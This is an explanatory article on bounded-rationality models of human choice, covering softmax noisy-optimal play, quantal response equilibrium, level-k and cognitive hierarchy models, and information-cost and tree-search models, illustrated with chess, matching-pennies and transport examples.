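# Bounded-rationality models of human decision makers: can human play be treated as noisy optimal play?

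## What does it mean to call human play a noisy version of optimal play?

Bounded-rationality models formally describe how people choose when they lack the information, time or calculating power to find the best option. Economists, cognitive scientists and machine-learning researchers use them to predict what people will do and to infer what people wanted from what they did. The most common kind starts from an ideal player who always takes the best action and then adds random error. Rival models attribute errors to more specific causes, such as shallow planning, false beliefs about the situation or fixed habits. Games are convenient for comparing the two approaches because the rules are explicit and the same situation can recur many times.

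One chess position is enough to introduce the vocabulary. White has four candidate moves. The *reward* is the immediate pay-off of an action in a situation, as the player counts it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that sets economists' methods beside those of machine learning, give the usual convention for chess: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Every move before the last earns nothing, so the merit of a move lies in what comes after it. The *value function* V measures this: it is the total reward a player can expect from a situation onward. The *action value*, written Q, is the same quantity for taking a given action first. With s for the position, a for the move and s′ for the position after the opponent's reply,

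Q(s, a) = reward of a in s + expected V(s′), and V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) over the available moves.

Against a perfect opponent, every chess position would be worth exactly 1 (a win), 0 (a draw) or −1 (a loss), but against an opponent who may make mistakes, its value can be a fraction. Suppose White is considering four moves. The first forces mate, so it is worth 1. The second, an attacking move, wins 85 games in 100, draws 10 and loses 5, so it is worth 0.8. The third, a quiet move, wins 60, draws 30 and loses 10, so it is worth 0.5. The fourth lets Black force a draw, so it is worth 0.

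A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in each situation. *Optimal play* is the policy that always takes an action of highest value, which here means playing the mating move every time. Rawat and Rust point out that the best policy almost always has this all-or-nothing form, and that this causes trouble when the model is compared with data. Different people choose differently in the same position, and so does one person on different days. A model of pure optimal play gives any lower-value choice a probability of zero, so a single quiet move would refute it.

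The economist Herbert Simon thought the classical theory of choice had a deeper problem than its lack of randomness. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he argued that there was no evidence that people perform the theory's calculations in any choice of real complexity. In chess, one of his examples, eight moves by each side from a middle-game position allow about 10²⁴ legal variations, yet in two positions that he tried, a simpler search needed fewer than 100. In this search, the player sorts outcomes coarsely (clearly won or not, say) and takes the first move that is good enough, without looking for the best. The threshold is the player's *aspiration level*, which rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. In 1956 Simon wrote that organisms "satisfice" rather than optimise, and the phrase "bounded rationality" followed a year later in his book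 *Models of Man*. Collins's *Simon's Models of My Life* quotes a later passage in which Simon likened the idea to natural selection, where survivors need only be fitter than their losing competitors. A satisficer with an aspiration level of 0.7 would play the attacking move if it came to mind before the mate. That choice is worse than optimal play but need not be random. It depends on the order of search, and Simon conceded that he had no theory of that order.

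### The softmax rule

Most of the later modelling took a different route and kept the optimal player's values while loosening the link between value and choice. The standard device is the *softmax rule*, which makes the probability of each action proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a in s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / sum over all available actions b of exp(βQ(s, b)).

Economists call this formula the logit rule, and machine-learning researchers call it Boltzmann rationality. Dragan's 2019 slides, *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction*, use the same formula for what she calls "noisy-rational" people, whose goals a robot has to guess. The number β, called the *choice precision*, sets how strongly differences in value affect the choice. When β is zero, the player picks at random, and as β grows without limit, the rule approaches optimal play.

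At β = 5, the exponentials for the four chess moves are about 148.4, 54.6, 12.2 and 1, which add up to 216.2. Dividing each by the total gives the middle column below.

| Move | Q | Chance at β = 1 | Chance at β = 5 | Chance at β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mating move | 1.0 | 36% | 69% | 98% |
| Attacking move | 0.8 | 29% | 25% | 2% |
| Quiet move | 0.5 | 22% | 6% | under 0.01% |
| Drawing move | 0 | 13% | 0.5% | practically nil |

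Only differences in value matter, so adding the same amount to all four values would leave every percentage unchanged. But if wins, draws and losses counted 1, ½ and 0, all the gaps would halve, and β would have to be 10 to produce the same behaviour. A β quoted without its pay-off scale is therefore a poor measure of how good a player is.

Anyone who adopts the rule accepts three claims about people. One is that they are more likely to choose better moves, so their most frequent choice is the best one. This claim is weaker than optimality, but it can still be false. A player who has never seen a particular mating pattern will usually miss it, whatever the value of β.

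The rule also makes large errors rarer than small ones. Rawat and Rust describe a simpler policy, common in machine learning, that takes the best action with a fixed probability and otherwise picks one of the remaining actions at random. A player using this policy, tuned to find the mate 69 per cent of the time, would choose each of the other three moves about 10 per cent of the time. It would give up the win for a certain draw as often as for a strong attack. The softmax player makes just as many errors but loses only about 0.08 of a point per decision on average, compared with about 0.18 for the simpler policy.

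The remaining claim is that errors are independent from one choice to the next, since no earlier choice appears in the formula. If White played the quiet move in this position last week, the chance of White playing it today is still 6 per cent. A *noisy-optimal model* is any model in which a person aims at optimal play but departs from it through independent random errors. Softmax is the best-known example.

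"Aims at optimal play" can mean more than one thing. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) gives two versions of the rule. In the first, Q is calculated assuming perfect play after the current move, and in the second, it allows for the player's own future errors. A sacrifice that wins only if White then finds five exact moves is worth 1.0 in the first version and perhaps much less in the second. Avoiding it is therefore an error under the first version but may be sensible under the second.

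### Two players with the same error rate

Whether errors are independent matters a great deal, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are ten recurring positions, each with one right move and one wrong move that loses 0.2. Anna and Boris both choose the wrong move on 3 visits in 10. Anna's errors are spread randomly over all ten positions, while Boris always plays seven positions correctly and always gets the other three wrong.

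Fitting the softmax rule to all the visits together gives β ≈ 4.2 for both players. The fit is also equally good for both, because with equal gaps in value, the probability that the fitted model gives to the data depends only on the number of errors, which is the same for each player. To see the difference between them, one has to sort the errors by position. Boris has three positions where he made an error on all ten visits. Under the rule, the chance of this happening at any one given position is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million.

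Boris's mistakes are *systematic errors*, meaning departures from optimal play that recur in the same or similar situations, so an observer can predict them. An opponent who has studied Boris can steer the game toward his three bad positions and benefit from his mistakes every time, whereas the same preparation against Anna gains nothing. Because Boris is perfectly steady, the β fitted to him measures how much the model leaves unexplained rather than how unsteady he is. Dragan concludes that a robot should doubt its model of a person who looks too far from optimal. Her slides also list ways in which people depart from the noisy-rational picture, including not knowing how the world responds to their actions, still learning, and being unable to plan far enough ahead. All of these can produce errors like Boris's. How often real players resemble him has to be determined from evidence, not from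 the formula.

### Where the randomness comes from

Researchers agree on the formula more than on its meaning. One reading is that the person makes mistakes. This is the natural reading in psychology, where the rule goes back to Duncan Luce's 1959 work on choice as a probabilistic process. White wants to win but judges the values of the moves imprecisely, and so sometimes picks the wrong one. A higher β means more accurate judgment or more care.

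The other reading comes from economics and assumes that people make no mistakes. Daniel McFadden developed it in the 1970s for single choices, and John Rust extended it to sequences of choices in 1987. Each action has a value that the observer can calculate and an extra pay-off that only the chooser knows. For example, a traveller may take the slow train because a friend is on it. The person always picks the action with the highest total, but the choices look random to the observer, who sees only the first part. If the hidden pay-offs are independent draws from the bell-like Gumbel (type 1 extreme value) distribution with spread σ, the choice probabilities follow exactly the softmax rule with β = 1/σ. Under this reading, a higher β means that the observer is missing less.

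A machine learning variant gives the decision maker a bonus of σ times the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. This again produces the softmax rule. Rawat and Rust are not persuaded that it describes people, because it is unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy. Another derivation starts from the effort of thinking and is closer to the psychologists' interpretation.

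Because the probabilities are identical, counting choices in a fixed situation can't show whether a person is making mistakes or responding to hidden pay-offs. But the two explanations imply different things about how well the person is doing. In the chess position at β = 5, if White's departures from the mating move are mistakes, her average pay-off is 0.92, compared with the mating move's calculated value of 1.0. If they instead reflect hidden pay-offs that average zero for each move, her average is about 1.08, because she chooses another move only when its hidden pay-off makes it worthwhile. A coach's advice would help in the first case but not in the second. Mistakes seem much more plausible in a serious chess game, where players mostly want to win and there is little room for hidden pay-offs, while hidden pay-offs seem much more plausible for a commuter.

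Independence is not obviously true under either reading. People repeat mistakes that they have not noticed, and a hidden pay-off such as a dislike of crowds persists from one day to the next. Rawat and Rust call the assumption restrictive and attribute it to computational convenience.

### The red bus and the blue bus

The softmax rule also counts duplicate options separately, as a well-known transport puzzle shows. A traveller values the car and the red bus equally and takes each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus, identical to the red one except for its colour. Intuitively, the car should keep its half and the two buses should split the rest. But the softmax rule gives each of the three equally valued options a third, so the car's share of trips falls from a half to a third.

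This happens because the softmax ratio between the probabilities of two actions is exp(β × the difference in their values), which doesn't depend on any third action. This property, called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, means that the car and the red bus, which were equally likely before the blue bus was added, must remain equally likely afterwards. Softmax satisfies the property exactly, although Cundy and Filan list it among the principles that softmax violates. The problem is that a sensible traveller's choices would not satisfy it.

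Economists attribute the fault to treating the hidden pay-offs of the two buses as independent draws, when the buses share whatever the observer cannot see about a bus ride. A modeller can let the hidden pay-offs be correlated, but then usually loses the simple formula. Rawat and Rust note that normally distributed hidden pay-offs, the obvious alternative, give no closed-form expression and need heavy computation.

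Duplicate options like the blue bus are common in board games, because two different moves often lead to the same position or the same forced win. If White had a second mating move in the example, the predicted chance of playing a mating move at β = 5 would rise from 69 to 81 per cent, even though the player is no more careful than before. Replacing the one quiet move with ten interchangeable ones would cut the chance of finding the single mate to 46 per cent. That drop may be realistic, if having many mediocre moves distracts people, or it may be an artefact of how the modeller counted the moves. Either way, an estimate of β depends in part on which moves the modeller lists as separate options.

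### Predicting choices and recovering values

Even if such a model predicts a person's behaviour well, it may not reveal what the person values. An *imitation model*, trained to predict a person's actions with no assumption about what they want, would predict Boris's moves almost perfectly after seeing him play each position a few times. But it would not show whether he misjudges the three bad positions or simply enjoys the kind of game that his moves lead to.

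That gap is harmless for some purposes, such as beating Boris at chess, which requires only a forecast of his moves. It matters when circumstances change or when somebody wants to act on the person's behalf. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark's tax on new cars, which has long been among the highest in the world and has varied little, so past sales are a poor guide to what a much lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated what Danish drivers want from a car and used those estimates to compute their choices under other taxes. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, the machine-learning counterpart, infers a person's reward from observed behaviour, given an assumption about how the person turns reward into action.

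That assumption can lead to mistakes that a good fit hides. Cundy and Filan imagine a person who crosses the city by taxi because taxis have worked well before, and who never thinks of borrowing a friend's bicycle, which would be faster. A model may correctly predict the person's next taxi ride but wrongly attribute it to a liking for taxis.

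## How are imperfect players modelled when the outcome depends on others?

The chess example took the opponent's behaviour as given, but in most games the opponent is also trying to predict the player. A model of imperfect players must therefore specify what each player believes about the others and how those beliefs lead to actions.

The standard solution in game theory is *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies, one per player, in which no player could gain by changing only their own policy. In equilibrium, each player takes only actions with the highest expected pay-off (a *best response*) and has correct beliefs about what the others will do.

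The main behavioural models each give up one of these two properties. Quantal response models let players make errors but assume their beliefs are correct, while level-k models let players hold wrong beliefs but assume they best respond to those beliefs (Evans and Prokopenko, 2021, *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency*).

### Quantal response equilibrium

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed quantal response equilibrium in 1995. In its usual form, every player applies the softmax rule to expected pay-offs, knowing that the others do the same. For each player i and action a,

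Pᵢ(a) = exp(λUᵢ(a)) / sum over all of i's actions b of exp(λUᵢ(b)),

where Uᵢ(a) is the pay-off that i can expect from a when the other players choose with their own probabilities P. The number λ is the choice precision, written β in the previous section. No player's equation can be solved alone, because the other players' probabilities sit inside U and depend in turn on Pᵢ. A solution is a *fixed point*, a set of probabilities that comes out unchanged when put into the right-hand sides. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that every finite game has at least one.

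For example, *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (Goeree and Holt, 2001) reports an experiment in which people played a version of matching pennies with the following pay-offs in cents, Row's listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 320, 40 | 40, 80 |
| Bottom | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

Row does well at Top-Left and Bottom-Right, and Column does well at the other two outcomes. Let q be the probability of Top and p the probability of Left. Row's expected gain from choosing Top over Bottom is 320p − 40, and Column's from choosing Left over Right is 40 − 80q. In a Nash equilibrium both gains must be zero, since a player who strictly preferred one action would always take it and the opponent would exploit that. So p is 12.5 per cent and q is 50 per cent. Row's probability depends only on Column's pay-offs, so raising Row's prize for Top-Left from 80,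 its value in the symmetric version of the game, to 320 should not change Row's behaviour.

When people played the game once, 96 per cent of row players chose Top and 16 per cent of column players chose Left. When Goeree and Holt cut the prize to 44, 92 per cent of row players chose Bottom. In the symmetric version, row players split almost evenly between Top and Bottom.

For quantal response equilibrium, the two equations are

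q = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(320p − 40))) and p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(40 − 80q))).

If λ = 0.05 and Row expects Left half the time, Row plays Top 99.8 per cent of the time. A column player who expects this plays Left only 12 per cent of the time, and if Row expects that, Row plays Top only 48 per cent of the time. Each player's expectations match the other's play only when Row plays Top about 82 per cent of the time and Column plays Left about 22 per cent of the time. The table gives the solution for other values of λ.

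| Choice precision λ | Top | Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 74% | 45% |
| 0.03 | 85% | 30% |
| 0.05 | 82% | 22% |
| 0.2 | 62% | 13% |
| Infinite (Nash) | 50% | 12.5% |
| Observed | 96% | 16% |

These predictions differ from those of Nash play with random noise added. If each player followed the Nash policy most of the time and otherwise picked at random, Row would still choose Top exactly 50 per cent of the time, however frequent the random picks. Softmax players cannot keep to the Nash policy, because it leaves Column indifferent but requires Column to choose Left one time in eight, whereas an indifferent softmax player chooses Left half the time. Left therefore becomes more common, which makes Top the better action for Row, and Row's shift to Top then pushes Column part of the way back toward Right.

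This feedback can move play far from the Nash equilibrium. In the traveller's dilemma, two people each name a sum of money. Both receive the lower sum, but if the sums differ, the person who named more pays a fixed amount to the other. Each would like to undercut the other slightly, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to name the lowest permitted sum. But if the payment is small and the other person is somewhat erratic, naming a high sum costs little. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, point out that for some versions of this game the softmax equilibrium puts nearly all the probability at the top of the range.

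In matching pennies, the model gets the direction right but not the size. If both players have the same λ, no value of λ predicts that more than about 85 per cent of row players choose Top, but 96 per cent did. With 16 per cent of column players choosing Left, Bottom was worth 11 cents less than Top, and 4 per cent of row players chose it. With 96 per cent of row players choosing Top, Left was worth 37 cents less than Right, and 16 per cent of column players chose it. The costlier error was therefore more common, whereas softmax with a single λ predicts that it should be rarer. Matching both percentages requires a λ of about 0.28 for row players and about 0.045 for column players, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the row players were six times as precise.

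Changing the assumptions about what players value may explain the gap better than changing the assumptions about noise. When Column plays Right, Top gives Column 80 cents and Bottom gives 40. Column mostly plays Right, so a row player who cares a little about Column has a further reason to choose Top. *Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China* (2023) reports that a quantal response model with such altruism fits Goeree and Holt's data. Its own experiment, at Tsinghua University, used the same pay-offs but 50 rounds. In earlier American experiments with repeated play, row players chose the action with the large prize about 60 to 64 per cent of the time. At Tsinghua the average was within about three percentage points of 50 per cent, and the best-fitting model treated row players as slightly spiteful.

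The study also suggests that people from collectivist cultures are better at taking another person's perspective, which would bring them closer to Nash play. That explanation does not fit well with the column players' behaviour. In one session they chose Left 29 per cent of the time, which made Top worth 121 cents to row players and Bottom 68. Row players who had predicted their partners' choices well would have chosen Top much more often than they did. Average play close to Nash equilibrium is therefore poor evidence that people are best-responding.

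### A limited number of steps

The rival family of models drops the assumption that players have correct beliefs about each other. The standard illustration is a guessing game called the beauty contest. Everyone in a large group picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is the person closest to two-thirds of the average. Since the average can't exceed 100, no guess above 67 makes sense. If nobody goes above 67, no guess above 44 makes sense, and so on down to zero, the only Nash equilibrium. But someone who guesses zero will almost certainly lose, because other people don't carry the reasoning that far.

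*Level-k models* assign each person a number of steps of reasoning. A level-0 player picks at random, so a group of them averages 50. A level-1 player guesses 33, believing that everyone else is at level 0. A level-2 player guesses 22, believing that everyone else is at level 1. When Rosemarie Nagel ran the game in the 1990s, first-round guesses clustered near 33 and 22. A level-1 player's mistake is a systematic error like Boris's, since it comes from a false belief and will recur until that belief changes, however carefully the player chooses.

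The *cognitive hierarchy model* of Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong (2004) makes players' beliefs slightly more realistic. A player at a given level knows the true proportions of all the lower levels but still assumes that nobody else reasons at that level or above. In the usual version, the levels follow a Poisson distribution whose mean, τ, is the model's only free parameter. At τ = 1.5, there are three level-1 players for every two level-0 players, so a level-2 player expects an average of 40 and guesses 27 rather than 22.

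Limited reasoning can also account for the matching pennies result. A level-1 Row assumes his opponent plays at random, so he expects an average of 180 from Top and 60 from Bottom, and chooses Top. A level-1 Column expects the same payoff from Left and Right and picks either. A level-2 Row still chooses Top, and a level-2 Column expects Top and chooses Right. A population with 8 per cent at level 0, 24 per cent at level 1 and 68 per cent at level 2 would produce exactly 96 per cent Top and 16 per cent Left. But two freely chosen proportions can often match two percentages, so the exact fit is weak evidence unless the same proportions also fit other games.

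*Quantal level-k*, which Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson introduced in 1994, combines limited steps of reasoning with softmax errors. Level-0 players choose at random. Level-1 players apply the softmax rule, with precision λ₁, to the pay-offs they expect against level 0. Level-2 players apply it, with precision λ₂, to the pay-offs they expect against level 1. Their belief about λ₁ may be wrong, so the model treats it as a separate parameter. The model has five free parameters, which are λ₁, λ₂, this belief, and the proportions of two of the three levels.

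Goeree and Holt's noisy introspection model (2004) does not fix the number of reasoning steps. A player considers what the other will do, what the other thinks the player will do, and so on without end. Precision falls by a constant factor at each step, so choices at distant steps become nearly random and have almost no effect on the player's decision.

*Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, 2009) connects the two families by letting players differ in precision and underestimate the precision of others. The cognitive hierarchy model is then a special case of quantal response.

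### Ten data sets

Each of these models did well on the games its inventors chose, but that gave little indication of which model to use on a new game. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2017), in *Predicting human behavior in unrepeated, simultaneous-move games*, tested five of them in the same way: quantal response equilibrium, level-k, the Poisson version of cognitive hierarchy, quantal level-k and noisy introspection. They pooled ten published data sets, with 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games, and converted all pay-offs to expected cents so that one value of λ could apply throughout. They divided the games into ten parts, fitted each model to nine and measured the probability it assigned to the choices in the tenth, then repeated this for every part and for ten different divisions. Because no game was in both the fitting and the test data at the same time, a model could not score well by memorising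 individual games.

Nash equilibrium could not be compared with the behavioural models unmodified, because in 82 per cent of the games every Nash equilibrium gave zero probability to some action that a participant had taken. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore added a chance of random choice and fitted its size. Random choice made up well over half of the resulting prediction. Even with this change, the Nash model did worse than all five behavioural models on all but two of the data sets.

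There was no clear winner between the idea that errors are rarer the more they reduce a player's payoff and the idea that players' reasoning is limited. Quantal response equilibrium and noisy introspection beat level-k and cognitive hierarchy on five data sets, and the order was reversed on five others, including the pooled one. Quantal level-k, which combines both ideas, was the best of the five models overall, although another model did significantly better on four data sets. The table gives some scores on the pooled data, including those of variants that Wright and Leyton-Brown built afterwards. Each score is how many times more probable the held-out choices were under the model than under random choice.

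| Model | Free numbers | Factor over random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Quantal level-k stopped at level 1 | 2 | 10⁸⁷ |
| Poisson cognitive hierarchy | 1 | about 10⁹⁰ |
| Quantal level-k | 5 | 10¹⁰⁸·⁷ |
| Poisson cognitive hierarchy with softmax errors | 2 | 10¹¹⁰·⁵ |
| Best variant (quantal level-k up to level 3) | 7 | 10¹¹³·⁵ |

The factors are so large because they multiply over many choices. Each held-out part contains about 1,390 choices, so quantal level-k gave a typical choice about 20 per cent more probability than random choice did, and Poisson cognitive hierarchy gave it about 16 per cent more. In a game with three actions, as most of these were, those probabilities are roughly 40 and 39 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for random choice. The ranking is statistically secure, but the models perform similarly and all of them leave a lot of behaviour unpredicted. The model in the first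 row, in which no player considers that the other might be thinking, already achieves most of the gain.

The fitted parameters make it harder to read the models as descriptions of how people think. Camerer and his colleagues had suggested τ = 1.5 as a reasonable guess for the average number of reasoning steps, but the pooled data put it between 0.70 and 0.76. Quantal level-k classed 32 per cent of players as level 0, a group that many earlier studies had treated as negligible. In the fitted model, level-2 players also believed that level-1 players' precision was 0.05, when its estimated value was 0.16. Wright and Leyton-Brown suspected that this mistaken belief allowed the model to approximate a cognitive hierarchy, since a level-1 player with low precision behaves much like a mixture of levels 0 and 1. Their two-parameter variant, which includes that mixture directly, predicted better with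 three fewer parameters. It still classed a large share of players as level 0, and Wright and Leyton-Brown concluded that non-strategic play may really be that common.

The model that predicts best on average may not be the best for a given game. In Goeree and Holt's matching pennies, 16 per cent of column players chose Left. Quantal level-k with its pooled estimates predicts about 37 per cent Left and 84 per cent Top, and plain quantal response at λ = 0.05 comes closer to the column players' choices. Wolff (2023), in *Heuristic Centered-Belief Players*, found that none of the popular models predicts the most common pattern of choices in a class of simple games where players want to avoid matching each other, although noisy introspection fits about half of his individual observations. He attributes the models' failure to a type of behaviour that they leave out.

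Larger data sets allow a more direct check for regularities that the models miss. In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2025), Jian-Qiao Zhu, Joshua Peterson, Benjamin Enke and Thomas Griffiths collected more than 90,000 choices in over 2,400 computer-generated matrix games. A neural network trained on these choices predicted new ones better than the leading behavioural theories, so part of what those theories count as noise is predictable. The researchers then restricted the network until they could interpret it. In the restricted network, how precisely people respond and how well they can reason about the other player both vary with the complexity of the game, and a single λ for all games would not capture this variation.

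### Can quantal response be wrong?

Quantal response equilibrium became popular because it fitted experimental data well, and Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, asked how much evidence such fits provide. In the economists' reading of the softmax rule, the hidden pay-offs must be independent draws from one particular distribution. McKelvey and Palfrey's general definition also allows hidden pay-offs that are correlated or have different distributions for different actions. Haile and colleagues proved that either is enough for the model to reproduce any choice frequencies in any single game, provided that every action has some chance of being chosen.

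Suppose a person picks option A 90 per cent of the time, although its known pay-off is 1 and option B's is 2. A modeller can account for this by giving B no hidden pay-off and A one that is +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, which averages zero. A's total pay-off is then 3 nine times in ten, which beats B's 2. The same construction works in a game, because the observed frequencies fix what everybody else does, and each player therefore faces options with known expected pay-offs. The modeller can choose hidden pay-offs for each player separately so that the observed frequencies are an equilibrium.

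Haile and colleagues did not regard this as a refutation of quantal response. It means that a good fit in one game is evidence for the model only to the extent that the modeller restricted its predictions beforehand. Without such restrictions, nothing about unknown pay-offs can be inferred from one game's choice frequencies. The softmax version does restrict predictions. As λ varies, its predictions for matching pennies trace a single curve, and the observed pair lies off it. But many applications fit a new λ to every treatment, which loosens the restriction somewhat. In other games the curve excludes very little, and Haile and colleagues advise researchers to work out the range of possible predictions before relying on a good fit.

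Goeree, Holt and Palfrey replied to an early draft by restricting behaviour instead of the hidden pay-offs. In a *regular quantal response equilibrium*, every action has a positive probability, and the probabilities change smoothly with expected pay-offs. An action becomes more likely when its own expected pay-off rises and the others stay the same (responsiveness), and better actions are more likely than worse ones (monotonicity). The softmax rule and many others satisfy all four conditions.

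In Goeree and Holt's matching pennies game, monotonicity requires Top to be the more common choice if Left has a probability above 12.5 per cent, and Left to be the less common choice if Top has a probability above 50 per cent. Both requirements are met only when Top is between 50 and 100 per cent and Left is between 12.5 and 50 per cent, which covers about 19 per cent of all conceivable pairs. The observed frequencies, 96 per cent for Top and 16 per cent for Left, fall within these ranges. Monotonicity therefore passes a test that the softmax rule with a common λ fails, though it also allows a wider range of outcomes.

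Comparisons between games are a more demanding test. Goeree and colleagues proved that in any regular quantal response equilibrium of this kind of game, raising Row's prize at Top-Left makes Row more likely to play Top, whereas Nash equilibrium predicts no change. In experiments, Top's share rose with the prize, from 8 per cent at 44 to about half at 80 and 96 per cent at 320.

Sensible people can still violate these conditions. Monotonicity holds if the hidden pay-offs are interchangeable between actions, but those for the car and the two buses in the previous section are not. Hidden pay-offs like these can lead people to choose a worse option more often than a better one. Haile and colleagues put more trust in observing the same people across several games and assuming only that the distribution of hidden pay-offs stays fixed.

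Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2019), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, built a test of quantal response equilibrium that works without assuming a particular distribution for the noise. If the hypothesis holds, choices must shift on balance toward actions whose expected pay-offs rose from one game to another, and the shifts over a longer series of games must not form a cycle. In a series of matching pennies games, the test rejected the hypothesis for the pooled data but did not reject it for more than half of the individual players.

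## How are limits on planning and thinking modelled?

A fitted precision or number of reasoning steps measures how far a player falls short of the ideal but doesn't explain why. In another group of models, players fall short because thinking takes time and effort, and people have limited amounts of both.

The simplest of these models treats thinking as a change to a *default policy*, p₀, which gives the probability of each action if the player does not think. Thinking shifts probability toward better actions, and the model assigns a higher cost to larger shifts. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, derive this cost from three assumptions: the cost of making an outcome certain depends only on its prior probability, it is higher for less probable outcomes, and the costs of successive steps add up. Only a logarithm satisfies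 all three, so making an outcome of probability p certain costs (1/β) log(1/p). Narrowing four equally likely moves to one therefore costs twice as much as narrowing them to two. The work needed to push a gas molecule into a fraction p of its box follows the same formula, which explains the title's reference to thermodynamics.

The player picks the policy p that maximises expected value minus this cost:

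sum over actions a of p(a)Q(a) − (1/β) × sum over a of p(a) log(p(a)/p₀(a)).

The second sum is the *relative entropy* of p with respect to p₀. It is zero when the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. To find the maximum, take the candidate policy

p*(a) = p₀(a) exp(βQ(a)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p₀(b) exp(βQ(b)) over all available actions b. Solving this equation for Q(a) and substituting the answer into the player's objective turns the objective into

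(1/β) log Z − (1/β) × (relative entropy of p with respect to p*).

The first term is the same for every p, and the second lowers the total unless p equals p*. The best policy is therefore p*, whose choice probabilities are proportional to default × exp(βQ). When β is very large, thinking carries little penalty and the player plays optimally, whereas a player with β equal to zero follows the default.

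If the default is uniform, it cancels out and leaves the plain softmax rule. In the chess position from the first section, with β = 5, always playing the mate would earn 1.0, minus a thinking penalty of 0.28 for narrowing four equally likely moves to one, leaving 0.72. The softmax policy earns 0.92 minus a penalty of 0.12, leaving 0.80. With that default, the thinking penalty and the entropy bonus differ only by a constant, so they produce the same choices. But under the thinking penalty, the player tolerates some randomness to save effort, without valuing it for its own sake. This partly answers Rawat and Rust, who doubted that anyone cares about the entropy of their own policy.

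The analysis changes if White has a habitual default. Suppose that, without thinking, White would play the quiet move 90 per cent of the time in positions of this type.

| Move | Q | Choice at β = 5, uniform default | Habitual default | Choice at β = 5, habitual default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mating move | 1.0 | 69% | 3.3% | 28% |
| Attacking move | 0.8 | 25% | 3.3% | 10% |
| Quiet move | 0.5 | 6% | 90% | 62% |
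| Drawing move | 0 | 0.5% | 3.3% | 0.2% |

White's most common choice is now the third-best move, and it remains the most common until β passes about 6.6. Her errors are systematic, going in the same direction on every visit. A player like Boris, with bad habits in three positions and good ones in the other seven, would make most of his mistakes in those three. The default can also handle duplicate options. If the traveller's default gives half its weight to the car and a quarter to each bus, the car keeps its half of the trips when the blue bus is introduced.

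A model with a freely chosen default can fit any choice frequencies, provided that none of them is zero. For frequencies P and values Q, a default proportional to P × exp(−βQ) reproduces P exactly. Haile and colleagues found the same problem with unrestricted hidden pay-offs. A modeller therefore has to get the default from something other than the choices being explained, such as the person's choices when rushed.

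One explanation of where the default comes from is *rational inattention*, a theory Christopher Sims introduced to economics in 2003. It assumes that people do not know the values of their options and choose how much to find out about them. *A Check for Rational Inattention* (Howard, 2023) explains that many of these models make the cost of information proportional to the resulting fall in uncertainty, measured by entropy. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that this cost leads to the same formula as above, where an action's default is how often the person chooses it on average across the situations they expect to meet. A move that rarely works in a familiar type of position then has a low default, so the player tends to miss it in the exceptional position where it wins.

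The cost in the information-cost model depends on how much the choice probabilities change, but not on how hard the calculation is. The model therefore treats a mate in one and a mate in seven as equally easy to find if they have the same value and the same default probability. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) make this objection to the softmax rule in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, using the example of a walker in a maze. The walker prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to reach, but settles for the blue star when the route to the orange one is harder to work out, even though the walk is no longer. No softmax model can account for this switch, because the values are the same in both mazes.

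### Searching a tree of moves

A model has to include a calculation to represent how difficult it is. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) does this for a game more complex than noughts and crosses but simpler than chess. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row in any direction wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, far too many for a player to examine, but a computer can work out the result of perfect play from almost any of them.

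The model chooses a move as follows.

1. With a fixed probability, it lapses and plays a random move. Otherwise it goes on to the next step.
2. It drops some of the patterns that could appear on the board, each with the same probability. The patterns are two, three or four pieces in a line, with the rest of the line empty. A dropped pattern stays out of the calculation for the whole of that move, which represents a lapse of attention.
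3. It scores a position by counting each side's remaining patterns, multiplying each count by a weight and subtracting the opponent's total from the player's own. Pieces near the centre add to the score, the patterns of the side to move count for more or less by a fitted factor, and every score includes some random noise.
4. It builds a tree of possible continuations. At each step it takes the line of play that currently looks best for both sides, adds every legal move at the end of that line, scores the resulting positions and discards (*prunes*) any move that scores too far below the best one. It then updates the scores further up the tree, assuming that each side picks its own best move.
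5. After each step, it stops with a fixed probability, or earlier if it has established the result for certain. It then plays the move with the highest score.

The fourth step is a *best-first search*, which explores promising lines deeply and the others very little. Suppose Black has two candidate moves, scored at 2.3 and 1.8. The model first evaluates White's replies to the 2.3 move. If one reply lowers the score to 0.3, the model rescores Black's move at 0.3, since White would choose that reply, and then searches the other candidate.

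The model has ten free parameters: five weights, the factor for the side to move, the pruning threshold, and the probabilities of lapsing, dropping a pattern and stopping. It can make blunders that look human, such as missing an immediate win. This can happen when it has dropped the relevant pattern, because the search prunes moves it rates as weak before checking whether any of them ends the game.

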